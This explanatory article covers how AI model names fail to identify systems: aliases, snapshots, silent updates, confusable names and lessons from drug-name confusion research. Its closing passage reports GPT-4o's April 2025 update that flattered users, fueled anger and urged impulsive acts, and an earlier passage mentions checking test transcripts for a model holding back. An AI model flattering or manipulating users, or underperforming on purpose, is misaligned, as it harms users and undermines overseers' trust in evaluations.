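# Mistaken AI model identity: confusable names, silent version changes and the errors they cause

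## What an AI model's name refers to

Mistaken AI model identity is the error of taking one AI system for another. People who test, buy, regulate or write about AI attach what they learn to a model's name, such as that it passed a safety test or gave a dangerous answer. Someone else later applies the finding to whatever system answers under that name. If that is a different system, the result is a misattribution, which means crediting or blaming one system for behavior that another system, or some other cause, produced.

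Some mistakes about a model's identity start with similar names. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol between July 9 and November 17, 2026, with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol released a week apart. Other mistakes can occur when the system behind a name changes, or when the same name refers to different systems at different hosts (companies that serve a model to users, whether or not they built it).

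This section follows one model, Claude Opus 5, from its training to a user's screen, using other models where they show a step more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests the company ran before release, presents Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8.

### From the training run to the screen

An AI model's name can cover several sets of weights, even before any customer has used the model. Weights are the learned numbers that a large language model uses to predict what comes next in a text, and they make up most of the model. Training adjusts them little by little, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. These checkpoints do not all behave alike. Developers also deliberately make side versions, such as a "helpful-only" model that lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's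 description of checking 1,000 test transcripts for signs that the model was refusing or holding back. The transcripts came from two partially trained copies, the final copy, and a helpful-only version, all of which went by the name Claude Opus 4.6.

At release, the developer picks one fixed version of the model, called a snapshot, and usually gives it its own identifier. (Anthropic's staff also call internal copies "snapshots", but from here on the word means a released version.) For example, the identifier of Opus 5 is claude-opus-5. Requesting a snapshot by its identifier is called pinning the model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind an identifier never change and that any updated version will ship under a new identifier.

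That promise does not cover the infrastructure around the model. On the same page, Anthropic lists three parts of it that can change while the identifier stays the same: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them for misuse, and the sampling logic that picks each word from the model's predictions. If a customer notices odd behavior from a previously stable identifier, Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, but outsiders have little means of confirming this.

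Many providers also offer aliases, which are convenience names that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. On Anthropic's own service, Opus 5 has no alias but some older models do, and it is hard to tell an alias from a snapshot by the name alone. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these newer names can be switched to a different snapshot.

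OpenAI openly changes the model behind its alias chat-latest. The *chat-latest* page describes the alias as pointing to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI logged four updates to it between June 24 and November 24, 2026. The rule for choosing the model also changed. In June the alias followed the Instant model, and from August it followed the latest model available to certain paying subscribers. Some names don't show whether the model behind them can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists a single snapshot, and its identifier is the bare model name, gpt-6-astra.

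A program reaches a model through an endpoint, which is the address and model name to which it sends its requests. The same model can have several endpoints. For example, Claude Opus 5 is called claude-opus-5 on Anthropic's own service and anthropic.claude-opus-5 on Amazon's Bedrock service. An endpoint also relies on serving software and hardware, and faults there can look like faults in the model. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models understood pictures. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Image-understanding scores from those first three days reflect the bug as well as the model, but the models' names did not change after the fix.

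OpenAI at least announced that fix, with a date and the names of the models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reserve the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects behavior and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier would count, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

Most people never see an endpoint and instead use a product, such as the Claude app, where the provider places a system prompt (standing instructions) ahead of every conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page of its documentation, lists versions of this model's system prompt dated July 24, October 30 and November 9. The October version adds a section on children's medicines, which instructs the model to look up the product's label and, if it can't, not to give a dose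 from memory. The November version adds guidance for users who want help deciding how to vote. A researcher who asked the app about a toddler's fever medicine in August and again in November would have seen the name Claude Opus 5 both times, but the model would have been following different instructions.

A tester who uses the programming interface (the API) gets none of these instructions, since Anthropic's *System prompts* page says the updates do not apply there. The published text is also incomplete, because Anthropic releases only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks the published prompts, reports similar changes to older models in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). He counts one revision for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two for Claude Opus 4, all without a new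 version number.

An answer may not come from the model the user chose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead. Anthropic said it would tell users each time the model switched, and that switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Opus 5 has since taken over this role, according to its system prompts. A complaint about "Fable 5" could therefore concern any of three models, depending on the request's topic and date.

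### When a name fixes a system

A model's configuration is everything that shapes its answers: weights, system prompt, filters, tools, routing, settings, serving software and hardware. Providers occasionally name a specific configuration, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which combines a model with software and medical search suited to clinical questions. Usually the public name identifies the configuration only loosely. *Version Drift*, in the newsletter tairc, adds the tester's setup to the list, including the prompt template, test questions and scoring method. A score can change because someone repaired the scoring script, even if the model is the same.

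Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, offer a precise way to say when a name does its job. Call the name i and the configuration s. A resolution, r, is whatever mechanism leads from one to the other:

r(i) = s

If the name doesn't lead to a model, perhaps because the provider has retired the model, they write r(i) = ⊥. The result may also depend on the circumstances of the request, c, such as its date, the user's region or the account type, in which case they write r(i; c).

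A context, C, is a range of such circumstances, for example one week, one country or all paying customers. The reference is stable over C if r(i; c) is the same s for every c in C. Stability therefore depends on C. An alias may be stable over an afternoon but not over a year, and a snapshot may be stable within one region but not across regions if customers elsewhere get an extra filter.

A claim about the system called i, for use in context C, is bound if the reference is stable over C and r(i) is not ⊥. The second condition excludes retired names, which satisfy the first trivially because they always resolve to nothing. If either condition fails, someone cannot later reliably use the name to identify the system that the claim was about.

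The claim that a certain model refuses 98% of dangerous requests (an invented figure) contains two assertions. The first is that somebody tested some configuration and it refused 98% of them. The second is that people who use the model's name in a given context will reach that configuration. If the name isn't tied to that configuration, the first assertion may still be true, but a failed replication is harder to interpret. When the name has a stable reference, a failed replication means that the original result was wrong or that the methods differed. Otherwise, the system may also have changed between the tests, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did in April 2025, when it became flattering under the same name.

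Ristea and Mavroudis illustrate degrees of stability with Git, the system that programmers use to record successive versions of their files. Each recorded version is a commit, and Git offers several ways to refer to one.

- A branch, such as "main", follows the newest commit. It moves by design.
- A tag, such as "v1.4.2", marks a release. By convention it stays where it is, but someone with the right permissions can move or delete it.
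- A commit hash is a string that Git computes from the content itself. Different content produces a different hash, so the reference is stable by construction.

An alias behaves like a Git branch. A snapshot identifier is closest to a tag, since only the provider's promise keeps it fixed. Hosted AI mostly lacks an equivalent of Git's hash. Abraham and Bucknall found one exception among the sixteen companies they examined, the host Replicate, which labels each deployment with a hash of its contents. None of the nine companies that serve their own models gave outsiders a way to verify that the system now in use is the one in the published safety evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall call this missing link a chain of custody.

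The definitions don't make clear when two configurations count as the "same". Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference unstable when the name leads to "materially different" configurations, but they set no threshold for what is material. Their own measurements show why one is needed. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names and recorded the "system fingerprint", a code OpenAI returned to identify the setup behind each answer. Even the most stable name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one accounted for only 18.8% of its 11,600 responses.

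The survey concludes that none of the names it covered referred consistently enough to the same system. There is strong evidence that OpenAI's code is useless as an identifier. The evidence that the systems differed in ways a user would notice is weaker, because OpenAI has not published what the code covers, and a change of server might alter the code without affecting the answers. It is probably unreasonable to expect any large service to keep its configuration exactly the same, so it is more useful to ask whether the configuration stayed the same in the respects that matter to a particular claim.

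### Six kinds of mismatch

Names and systems can come apart in six ways that matter here. They often occur together.

| Mismatch | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar names for different systems | i₁ resembles i₂, but r(i₁) ≠ r(i₂) | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| One name for a changing system | r(i; May) ≠ r(i; June) | DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, which led to a succession of models over nineteen months (Abraham and Bucknall) |
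| One name for several systems at once | r(i; host A) ≠ r(i; host B) | GPT-5 models on Microsoft's Azure, with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks (Abraham and Bucknall) |
| Several names for one system | r(i₁) and r(i₂) share the same weights | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| A tested version that differs from the released one | s (tested) ≠ r(i) | Some danger scores for Claude Opus 4.7, which are the highest across several internal versions (Abraham and Bucknall) |
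| A model that names itself wrongly | the name in the answer ≠ i | A model that gives a competitor's name when a user asks what it is |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights but different safeguards, so they are one system only in a limited sense. For some purposes, the shared weights are enough to draw conclusions about one model from the other. At the launch of the earlier pair, Anthropic measured misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. The same inference would fail for a question about hacking, because Fable's classifiers intervene. When a model correctly names itself, the answer can be less informative than it looks, because the name may already be in its system prompt, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 5 in the app.

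Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors and nurses pick out thousands of products largely by name, and a wrong-drug error, in which a patient is prescribed or given a different drug from the one intended, can kill. Researchers have studied look-alike, sound-alike drug names at length. Manufacturers also sometimes reformulate a product and keep its brand name, but a pill does not change after the pharmacist dispenses it, and a laboratory can analyze it if something goes wrong. A hosted model can change between two questions in the same conversation, and the user has no copy of the earlier version to test. Drug research is therefore likely to be most useful on similar names, because in both fields that error begins when a person mistakes one name for another.

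## Names that look or sound alike

People mistake one drug name for another mainly by misreading it, mishearing it, misremembering it or picking the wrong line from a list. The same errors can happen with AI model names, but nearly all the measurements researchers have made are for drugs.

### How people confuse two names

Misreading was common when doctors wrote prescriptions by hand. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*, Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety at University College London, describes doctors who had the right drug in mind but wrote its name so poorly that a nurse or pharmacist read it as another drug. Bad handwriting matters little for AI models, whose names are almost always typed, but a hurried reader can still confuse similar names in print.

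Mishearing depends partly on what the listener already knows. In *Listen Carefully*, Lambert, Dickey and colleagues (2010) asked clinicians and lay people to identify spoken drug names against background noise. People did better with familiar and frequently prescribed names. Similarity to other drug names made the task harder only for the clinicians, presumably because lay people didn't know the other names well enough to confuse them. Wrong answers were almost always the names of more frequently prescribed drugs.

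People probably also mistake unfamiliar AI model names for familiar ones, as they do with drug names. Someone who half-hears the name of a week-old model in a meeting may well write down the name of its better-known predecessor. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the drug result may not fully apply, because spoken model names often differ by a number.

Similarity can help people recall a set of names while making it harder to tell two of them apart. In *Immediate Free Recall of Drug Names*, Lambert, Chang and Lin showed 30 pharmacists and 66 college students three drug names at a time and asked them to write the names down immediately. Both groups made fewer errors with familiar names, and also when the three names had similar spellings. A shared ending such as "-amine" probably gives people a cue for searching their memory.

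Only a minority of the errors in that research were confusions between drugs. In the first experiment, with 15 pharmacists, 158 of 192 errors were misspellings, such as "Anuphin" for Anuphen. Only a few of the rest could have substituted one real drug for another, such as Decadron for Decaspray. The difference matters for AI models because a service will normally reject a request if the programmer misspells the model's identifier and no such model exists, but will accept it without warning if the slip produces another valid name.

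Electronic prescribing has made it more common to pick the wrong item from a list. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) describes staff who recorded a patient's penicillin allergy as an allergy to penicillamine, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Some systems show an alphabetical list in which penicillamine comes just above penicillin. Others let staff search only for individual drugs, and since "penicillin" is the name of a group, typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. A search of three years of incident reports found 315 relevant cases. In one of them, a nursing home patient with a known penicillin allergy received penicillin and died.

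Familiarity can't explain this error, since penicillin is the better-known drug. Staff chose the rarer name because of the screen's layout. The Pharmaceutical Journal also reports the death in May 2024 of a three-week-old baby, Sidra Aliabase, after a doctor chose sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride from a drop-down menu. Those two names share only their first word and are easy to tell apart when seen side by side.

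People also confuse numbers when choosing from a list. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions*, a survey of pharmacy software users, cites Dutch research on incidents in community pharmacies that involved information technology. Staff had chosen the wrong drug in 41% of these incidents. Confusion between strengths of a drug played a part in nearly half of incidents, and similar names in a third. Pramipexole, for example, comes in tablets of 3.75 mg and 0.375 mg. Many AI model names also differ by a digit or a decimal point.

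### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers can measure how similar two names are without asking anyone's opinion. Two of the simplest measures compare the spelling of names, such as those of the heart drugs dopamine and dobutamine.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one name into the other. A change can insert a letter, delete one or replace one. To get from dopamine to dobutamine, replace the p with a b, then insert a u and a t. The edit distance is therefore 3. Three changes mean more in a short name than in a long one, so it is usual to divide by the length of the longer name, which here is 10 letters. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical):

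1 − 3/10 = 0.70

The other measure counts shared pairs of neighboring letters, known as bigrams. Dopamine contains seven pairs (do, op, pa, am, mi, in, ne) and dobutamine contains nine (do, ob, bu, ut, ta, am, mi, in, ne). They have five in common: do, am, mi, in and ne. The score is twice the number of shared pairs, divided by the total number of pairs in both names:

2 × 5 / (7 + 9) = 0.625

Measures that count edits often agree with those that compare letter pairs, but changing one letter in the middle of a name counts as one edit and changes two letter pairs. Other measures first convert the letters into codes for their sounds, so names that sound alike get high similarity scores even if their spellings differ.

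### How well similarity predicts errors with drugs

Lambert, Lin and colleagues (1999), in *Similarity as a Risk Factor in Drug Name Confusion Errors*, tested whether scores like these can tell confusable pairs from ordinary ones. They collected 1,127 pairs of names from published reports of look-alike and sound-alike errors. For comparison, they randomly paired the same 1,423 names to make another 1,127 pairs. Because both groups used the same names, the length or popularity of individual names could not easily explain the results. They calculated 22 measures of similarity for every pair.

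The confused pairs were much more similar than the random pairs on every measure. Their average letter-pair score was 0.42, compared with 0.07 for the random pairs. The odds of a pair being a reported error rose steeply with similarity. Among pairs with an edit-distance score of at least 0.5, 812 were reported errors and 12 were random pairs. Among those that scored below about 0.1, 5 were reported errors and 277 were random pairs.

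The best single measure, which used runs of three letters and gave extra weight to the start of the name, sorted 93% of pairs correctly. A combination of three measures sorted 95% correctly, but the improvement could be due to chance. The combination caught 93.7% of the reported errors and correctly cleared 95.9% of the random pairs. These figures come from pairs not used to fit the model, so they don't simply reflect tuning to the data.

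Even a test this accurate would produce mostly false alarms in practice, because very few of all possible pairs are known errors. The 1,423 names can form about a million pairs, of which 1,127, or roughly one in 900, are reported errors. If the test flagged 4.1% of the remaining pairs, it would flag more than 40,000 that nobody had reported, and only about one flagged pair in 40 would be a reported error. The paper's estimate that one flagged name in 24 would be a false alarm holds only if half of all pairs are confusable, as in its sample. The paper acknowledges that the test would perform poorly at realistic rates and recommends it as a first screen before experts review the names.

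The choice of cases probably also exaggerates the role of similarity. The pairs came from published lists of look-alike and sound-alike errors, which would be unlikely to include a mix-up between two very different names. Lambert and colleagues point out that the reports were voluntary, and that their study had no information on how often each error occurred or how serious it was and considered only the drugs' names.

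A later paper, *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023), found that many drug names known to be confused with each other are not especially similar. It examined 95 pairs of generic names for which American safety bodies recommend tall man lettering (capitals that pick out the differing letters). It scored each pair from 0 to 100 using Food and Drug Administration software that averages a spelling score and a sound score. Karet works for the program that assigns generic names in the United States.

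The average pair scored 69.5, just under the threshold of 70 for high similarity. Almost half the pairs reached that threshold, and hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone scored highest, at 90. But 36% scored 65 or less, and matches in that range are too common among proposed drug names to disqualify a name. Metformin and metronidazole scored lowest, at 46. Either people confuse some pairs for reasons other than similarity, or the score omits a relevant kind of similarity.

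Karet also compared each name with all the other marketed names in two databases. The names had an average of 11 highly similar neighbors, and dopamine had the most, 52. For 72% of the names, at least one other drug name was more similar than the partner on the list. If similarity alone caused errors, people should have reported confusion with those closer neighbors instead. But the study had no comparison group of drugs that people don't confuse, so it can't show how much similarity adds to the risk.

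Better evidence comes from experiments whose results researchers have compared with errors in pharmacies. *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* (Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 37 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians on 77 drug names. The participants saw or heard each name under conditions that made it hard to perceive or remember, then typed it and chose it from a menu. Names with high error rates in these tests also tended to have high error rates at a national pharmacy chain. The correlation was 0.50, which is substantial but means the tests accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the chain's error rates.

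The 2025 study also scored names one at a time instead of in pairs. People confuse hydroxyzine with hydralazine, for example, but also with Hydrocet, Thorazine and hydrochlorothiazide. A name with many moderately similar neighbors could cause more errors overall than one with a single very similar neighbor.

### Error reports without denominators

Much of this field relies on voluntary reports. These can prove that a mix-up happened, but calculating a rate also requires the number of occasions on which it could have happened. Franklin estimates that staff report only about one in 100 prescribing errors and one in 1,000 errors in giving drugs to patients. The 315 penicillamine reports therefore can't show how often staff record a penicillin allergy wrongly.

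People easily forget that reported errors may not represent all errors, as a well-known statistic about drug names shows. In 1999, Lambert and colleagues wrote that about one in four of the medication errors reported to an American program involved similar names. In *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (2015), Bryan, Aronson and colleagues wrote that such confusion accounts for up to one in four medication errors, without the word "reported". The share among all errors could be much higher or lower, depending on which errors people report.

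*Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) did have a denominator for its count of name confusions. At a university hospital in Chicago and its clinics, the ordering software displayed an alert when a clinician ordered certain drugs for a patient with no matching illness on record, such as the diabetes drug metformin for a patient without a diabetes diagnosis. The researchers counted a name confusion if the clinician abandoned the order and, within five minutes, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Two other clinicians then checked the patient's records, and the researchers excluded the case if either found a plausible reason for the first drug.

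A review of 127,458 alerts identified 176 drug name confusions, or 1.4 per 1,000. Of these, 100 involved fluticasone and fluticasone nasal, where one name contains the other. The 176 cases covered 39 different pairs, 36 of which were missing from the most widely circulated list of confusable names. Lists compiled from voluntary reports evidently miss many of the pairs that people confuse at a given hospital.

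Pairs with the same first three letters accounted for 81% of the confusions. That fits with people typing a few letters and choosing the wrong suggestion, although the researchers could not confirm how each error happened. This kind of selection error may also explain why people confuse metformin with metronidazole, as the hospital's staff did three times. The names have little in common except that both begin with "met".

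The figure of 1.4 per 1,000 covers only the selected drugs that triggered alerts, and only the errors that a clinician noticed after seeing an alert, so it is not the total rate of confusion. The study also can't show that similarity causes errors, because its definition of a confusion required the two names to be similar.

### Similarity scores for AI names

Anthropic released a model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October 2024, and sold both under that name. Only their identifiers differed, claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. These differ in three of 26 characters, so their edit-distance similarity is 1 − 3/26 = 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the drug names dopamine and dobutamine. After October 2024, a test result reported only for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could refer to either model. Some users began calling the second one "Claude 3.6", which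 helped in conversation but did not match any identifier.

Shortening model names can make them more similar, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this large reasoning model in January 2025, along with several much smaller "distilled" models. It made these by training existing models from other families on the large model's answers. It named one of them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which identifies it as a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with about 7 billion weights. Ollama, a tool for running models on a personal computer, listed that model as deepseek-r1:7b and the full model, which has 671 billion weights, as deepseek-r1:671b.

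The two Ollama labels have an edit-distance score of 0.88. DeepSeek's own names for the same two models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, score 0.41. Someone who ran the small model on a laptop could easily report that "DeepSeek-R1" had failed a task the full model might have managed. As in the fluticasone errors, the small model's name contains the full model's name.

The table applies both measures to these names and to some others, ignoring capital letters.

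| Pair of names | Edits | Edit-distance score | Letter-pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dopamine, dobutamine | 3 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| penicillin, penicillamine | 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| metformin, metronidazole | 9 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| deepseek-r1:7b, deepseek-r1:671b | 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
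| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both measures surprisingly give GPT-4o and o4-mini a score of 0. Both models were available in ChatGPT in 2025, and their names are easy to mix up because the "4" and the "o" swap places. Turning one name into the other takes seven edits, as many as the longer name has characters, and the names have no letter pairs in common. Some versions of edit distance count a swap of two neighboring characters as one edit, but that doesn't help here because the swapped characters are at the end of one name and the start of the other.

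GPT-4o and o4-mini both have a 4 and an o in their names, so a reader who remembers only those characters can't tell which model was meant. The o in GPT-4o stands for "omni", because the model handles text, sound and images, while o4-mini belongs to a separate series of reasoning models. There was also a GPT-4o mini. Written as gpt-4o-mini, its name has a similarity of 0.55 to o4-mini, based on edit distance.

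High scores can be misleading too, because models from one company usually share a family name. The names claude-opus-5 and claude-haiku-4-5 have an edit-distance score of 0.63, mostly because both begin with "claude-". In the 1999 drug study, the best cutoff for this measure was about 0.34. A screen with that cutoff would flag a large share of the pairs of model names from any one AI company, including many that nobody is likely to confuse. Removing the family name before scoring would help, but someone would then have to decide which parts of a name people read.

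Like AI models in the same family, related generic drugs often share part of their names. Many of these names end in a standard stem that indicates what the drug does, such as "-mab" for certain antibodies, so the names of related drugs look alike by design. Bryan and colleagues examined 7,987 names for the confusion that this system might cause, and Karet found that 31% of the listed error pairs shared a stem. An AI family name identifies the maker and perhaps the general type of model, but the rest of the name has to distinguish one release from another.

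The part of a model name after the family name is often mostly digits, and edit distance counts every character equally. Two edits turn "7b" into "671b", although one model is nearly a hundred times the size of the other. One edit separates GPT-6.1 Sol from GPT-6.2 Sol, and the digit doesn't show how much their behavior differs. A reader also has nothing to check a wrong digit against, whereas a misspelled word often looks wrong.

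A similarity score also doesn't reflect where a name appears. In an alphabetical list, the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet identifiers would be next to each other, like penicillamine and penicillin, while GPT-4o and o4-mini would probably be far apart. In the hospital data, shared first letters appear especially risky when people type part of a name and choose from suggestions. Typing "claude-3-5-sonnet-2024" would bring up both identifiers, and the user would have to know the right month to choose between them.

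### Family and tier names in 2026

AI companies have recently relied more on words to tell their models apart. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol for the flagship model, Terra for everyday work and Luna for the fastest and cheapest model. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family*, the number gives the generation and the word gives the level of capability. Anthropic uses Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in a similar way, and added Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Google's Gemini models have more conventional labels, including Flash, Pro and Ultra.

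The words make it easier to tell the levels apart. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have an edit-distance score of 0.60, much lower than the scores for successive versions of Sol. In *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*, Osmani welcomed the change and found the levels much clearer. But the words don't distinguish generations, so the names of the four Sol models differ only in their numbers.

A reader also has to know which part of the name to compare. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, but someone who looked only at the version numbers might expect Terra to be clearly better.

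Companies have reasons to avoid a common naming system. 爱范儿's *手机Pro Max还在大乱斗，AI模型的名字怎么都卷到“神话”了* (2026), a Chinese article on product names, compares AI companies with phone makers, several of which are reportedly adopting Apple's "Pro Max" label for their most expensive models. It argues that phones in a range are roughly ordered from worse to better, while AI customers often use several models at once and may want a small one for its speed. Distinctive names also help each company's brand and probably reduce confusion between companies, since nobody is likely to mistake "Sonnet" for "Luna". According to the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has joked that the company is better at research than at naming and has agreed that its names needed an overhaul.

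Menus can add to the confusion by showing only part of a model's name. *Model Confusion*, a newsletter post, describes a version of the Gemini app that offered "Fast" and "Thinking" under the heading "Gemini 3". The writer assumed that "Thinking" meant Gemini 3 Pro, because the previous generation had worked that way. After watching the daily usage limits change for weeks, the writer decided that "Thinking" was more likely a setting of the lighter Flash model, and corrected two months of posts that had named Pro as the source of answers that may have come from Flash. Google had not confirmed that "Thinking" used Flash, so the correction might also be wrong.

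The same problem affects models that anyone can download. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of naming on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that users struggled to tell LLaVA-Plus, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-Next apart and to identify the latest or best. It also describes a typo by engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia that gave the wrong architecture type in the documentation for a speech recognition model called Parakeet. Users had trouble loading the model and spent considerable time finding out why. That trouble alerted them to a mistake, but a person who downloads the wrong LLaVA model will probably find that it loads and answers questions normally.

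### How often people choose the wrong model

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people select or cite the wrong AI model. The cases above show only that some names can mislead careful users. Complaint counts are a poor guide to the rate, because a popular model can attract more complaints than an obscure one even if each of its users is less likely to make a mistake. People who never notice their mistake also won't complain.

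Researchers could begin with an experiment like the one on 77 drug names, briefly showing people model names, asking them to choose each name from a menu, and counting the errors. The experimenter would know the correct name each time, which is hard to establish in everyday use. The results would show which names are easiest to confuse under those conditions. To find out whether the results predict real mistakes, researchers would also need records of actual use, like those the drug researchers had from the pharmacy chain.

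AI providers have such records and could adapt the hospital study's method by counting how often a customer sends a request to one model and then switches within minutes to another with a similar name. But people also switch models to compare them, to save money or because they disliked the first answer. Galanter and colleagues could rule out many innocent explanations because a drug treats particular illnesses, and the patient's records showed whether the first order made sense. General-purpose models rarely have such specific uses. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol can both write a program or summarize a contract, so the task seldom shows that someone chose the wrong one.

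## One name whose system changes over time

A user can pick the right name from a menu and still get a different system from the one they used last month. Providers keep changing hosted models after release to fix faults, cut costs or make the answers more pleasant, often without renaming them. How badly this misleads people depends on how much the behavior changes and what the provider tells the public.

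### What makes an update silent

Abraham and Bucknall's main definition of a silent update requires a material effect on behavior, but their list of terms also covers undisclosed system changes without one. Requiring a material effect is more useful, because few customers would want a notice every time a provider replaces a server.

A precise definition also has to allow for chance. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a configuration has no single fixed answer to a request, only a probability for each possible answer. Write p(y | x, s) for the probability that configuration s gives answer y to request x. Suppose a name led to configuration s₁ in May and s₂ in June. The change is a silent update if it meets three conditions:

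- The configurations differ, so s₁ ≠ s₂.
- The probabilities p(y | x, s₁) and p(y | x, s₂) differ materially for some requests that people actually make.
- No public record ties the change to a named version and a date.

Providers normally give an announced release a new name, and the old name still refers to the old system. A documented alias move changes which system a name refers to, but the provider publishes the date and the new version. Customers can easily miss the notice, but anyone who later investigates a strange result can find out which version produced it.

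Random variation can look like a configuration change even when nothing has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming tasks to seven Claude models, running each task three to five times. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign of silent infrastructure changes, but they also found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another.

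Suppose a model passes a test 80% of the time. The chance that it passes three runs in a row and then fails at least one of the next three is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 25%. Among 25 tasks, a reversal like the one with Sonnet 4 would not be surprising even if the system had not changed.

Larger samples help. If a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests in May and 85 of 100 in June, the standard error of the difference (roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce) is

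√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.047

The refusal rate fell by 0.05, which chance could easily explain in a small test. With 1,000 requests each time, the standard error falls to about 0.015, and a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. Even then, the tester learns only that the behavior changed. The cause could be new weights, a new prompt, a new filter or a fault in the serving software.

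### New weights under an old name

The identifier deepseek-chat pointed to ten documented releases in succession over nineteen months, and none of the changes was silent. DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives a date and version for each, and for one more in 2026.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
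| December 26, 2024 | V3 |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 |
| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash |

A researcher who reports testing "deepseek-chat in September 2025" could mean any of three models. Neighboring versions sometimes differ greatly. DeepSeek reported that the March 2025 upgrade raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. A reader who knows the exact date of a test can usually work out the version from the log. A paper's publication date is a poor substitute, since the tests may be months older.

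Documentation can also be wrong. In January 2025, DeepSeek introduced deepseek-reasoner as the name for its new model R1, and in the next sentence told developers to use that name to call V3.

A version number in a model's identifier doesn't guarantee that users get that version. DeepSeek launched deepseek-v4-flash in April 2026, and on July 31 put a retrained model behind the same identifier, leaving its app unchanged. On September 10 it retired V4 Flash and, to keep customers' programs working, began routing requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, DeepSeek reported 82.7 for the July model and 90.6 for V4.1 Flash. A programmer who missed the notice might credit the improvement to a recent change in their own code.

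OpenAI kept much vaguer records of GPT-4o. In August 2024, it announced an update in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer, but wrote that it could not yet explain in detail how the answers differed. In January 2025, it moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The model's name in ChatGPT remained GPT-4o throughout.

The best-known change came in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

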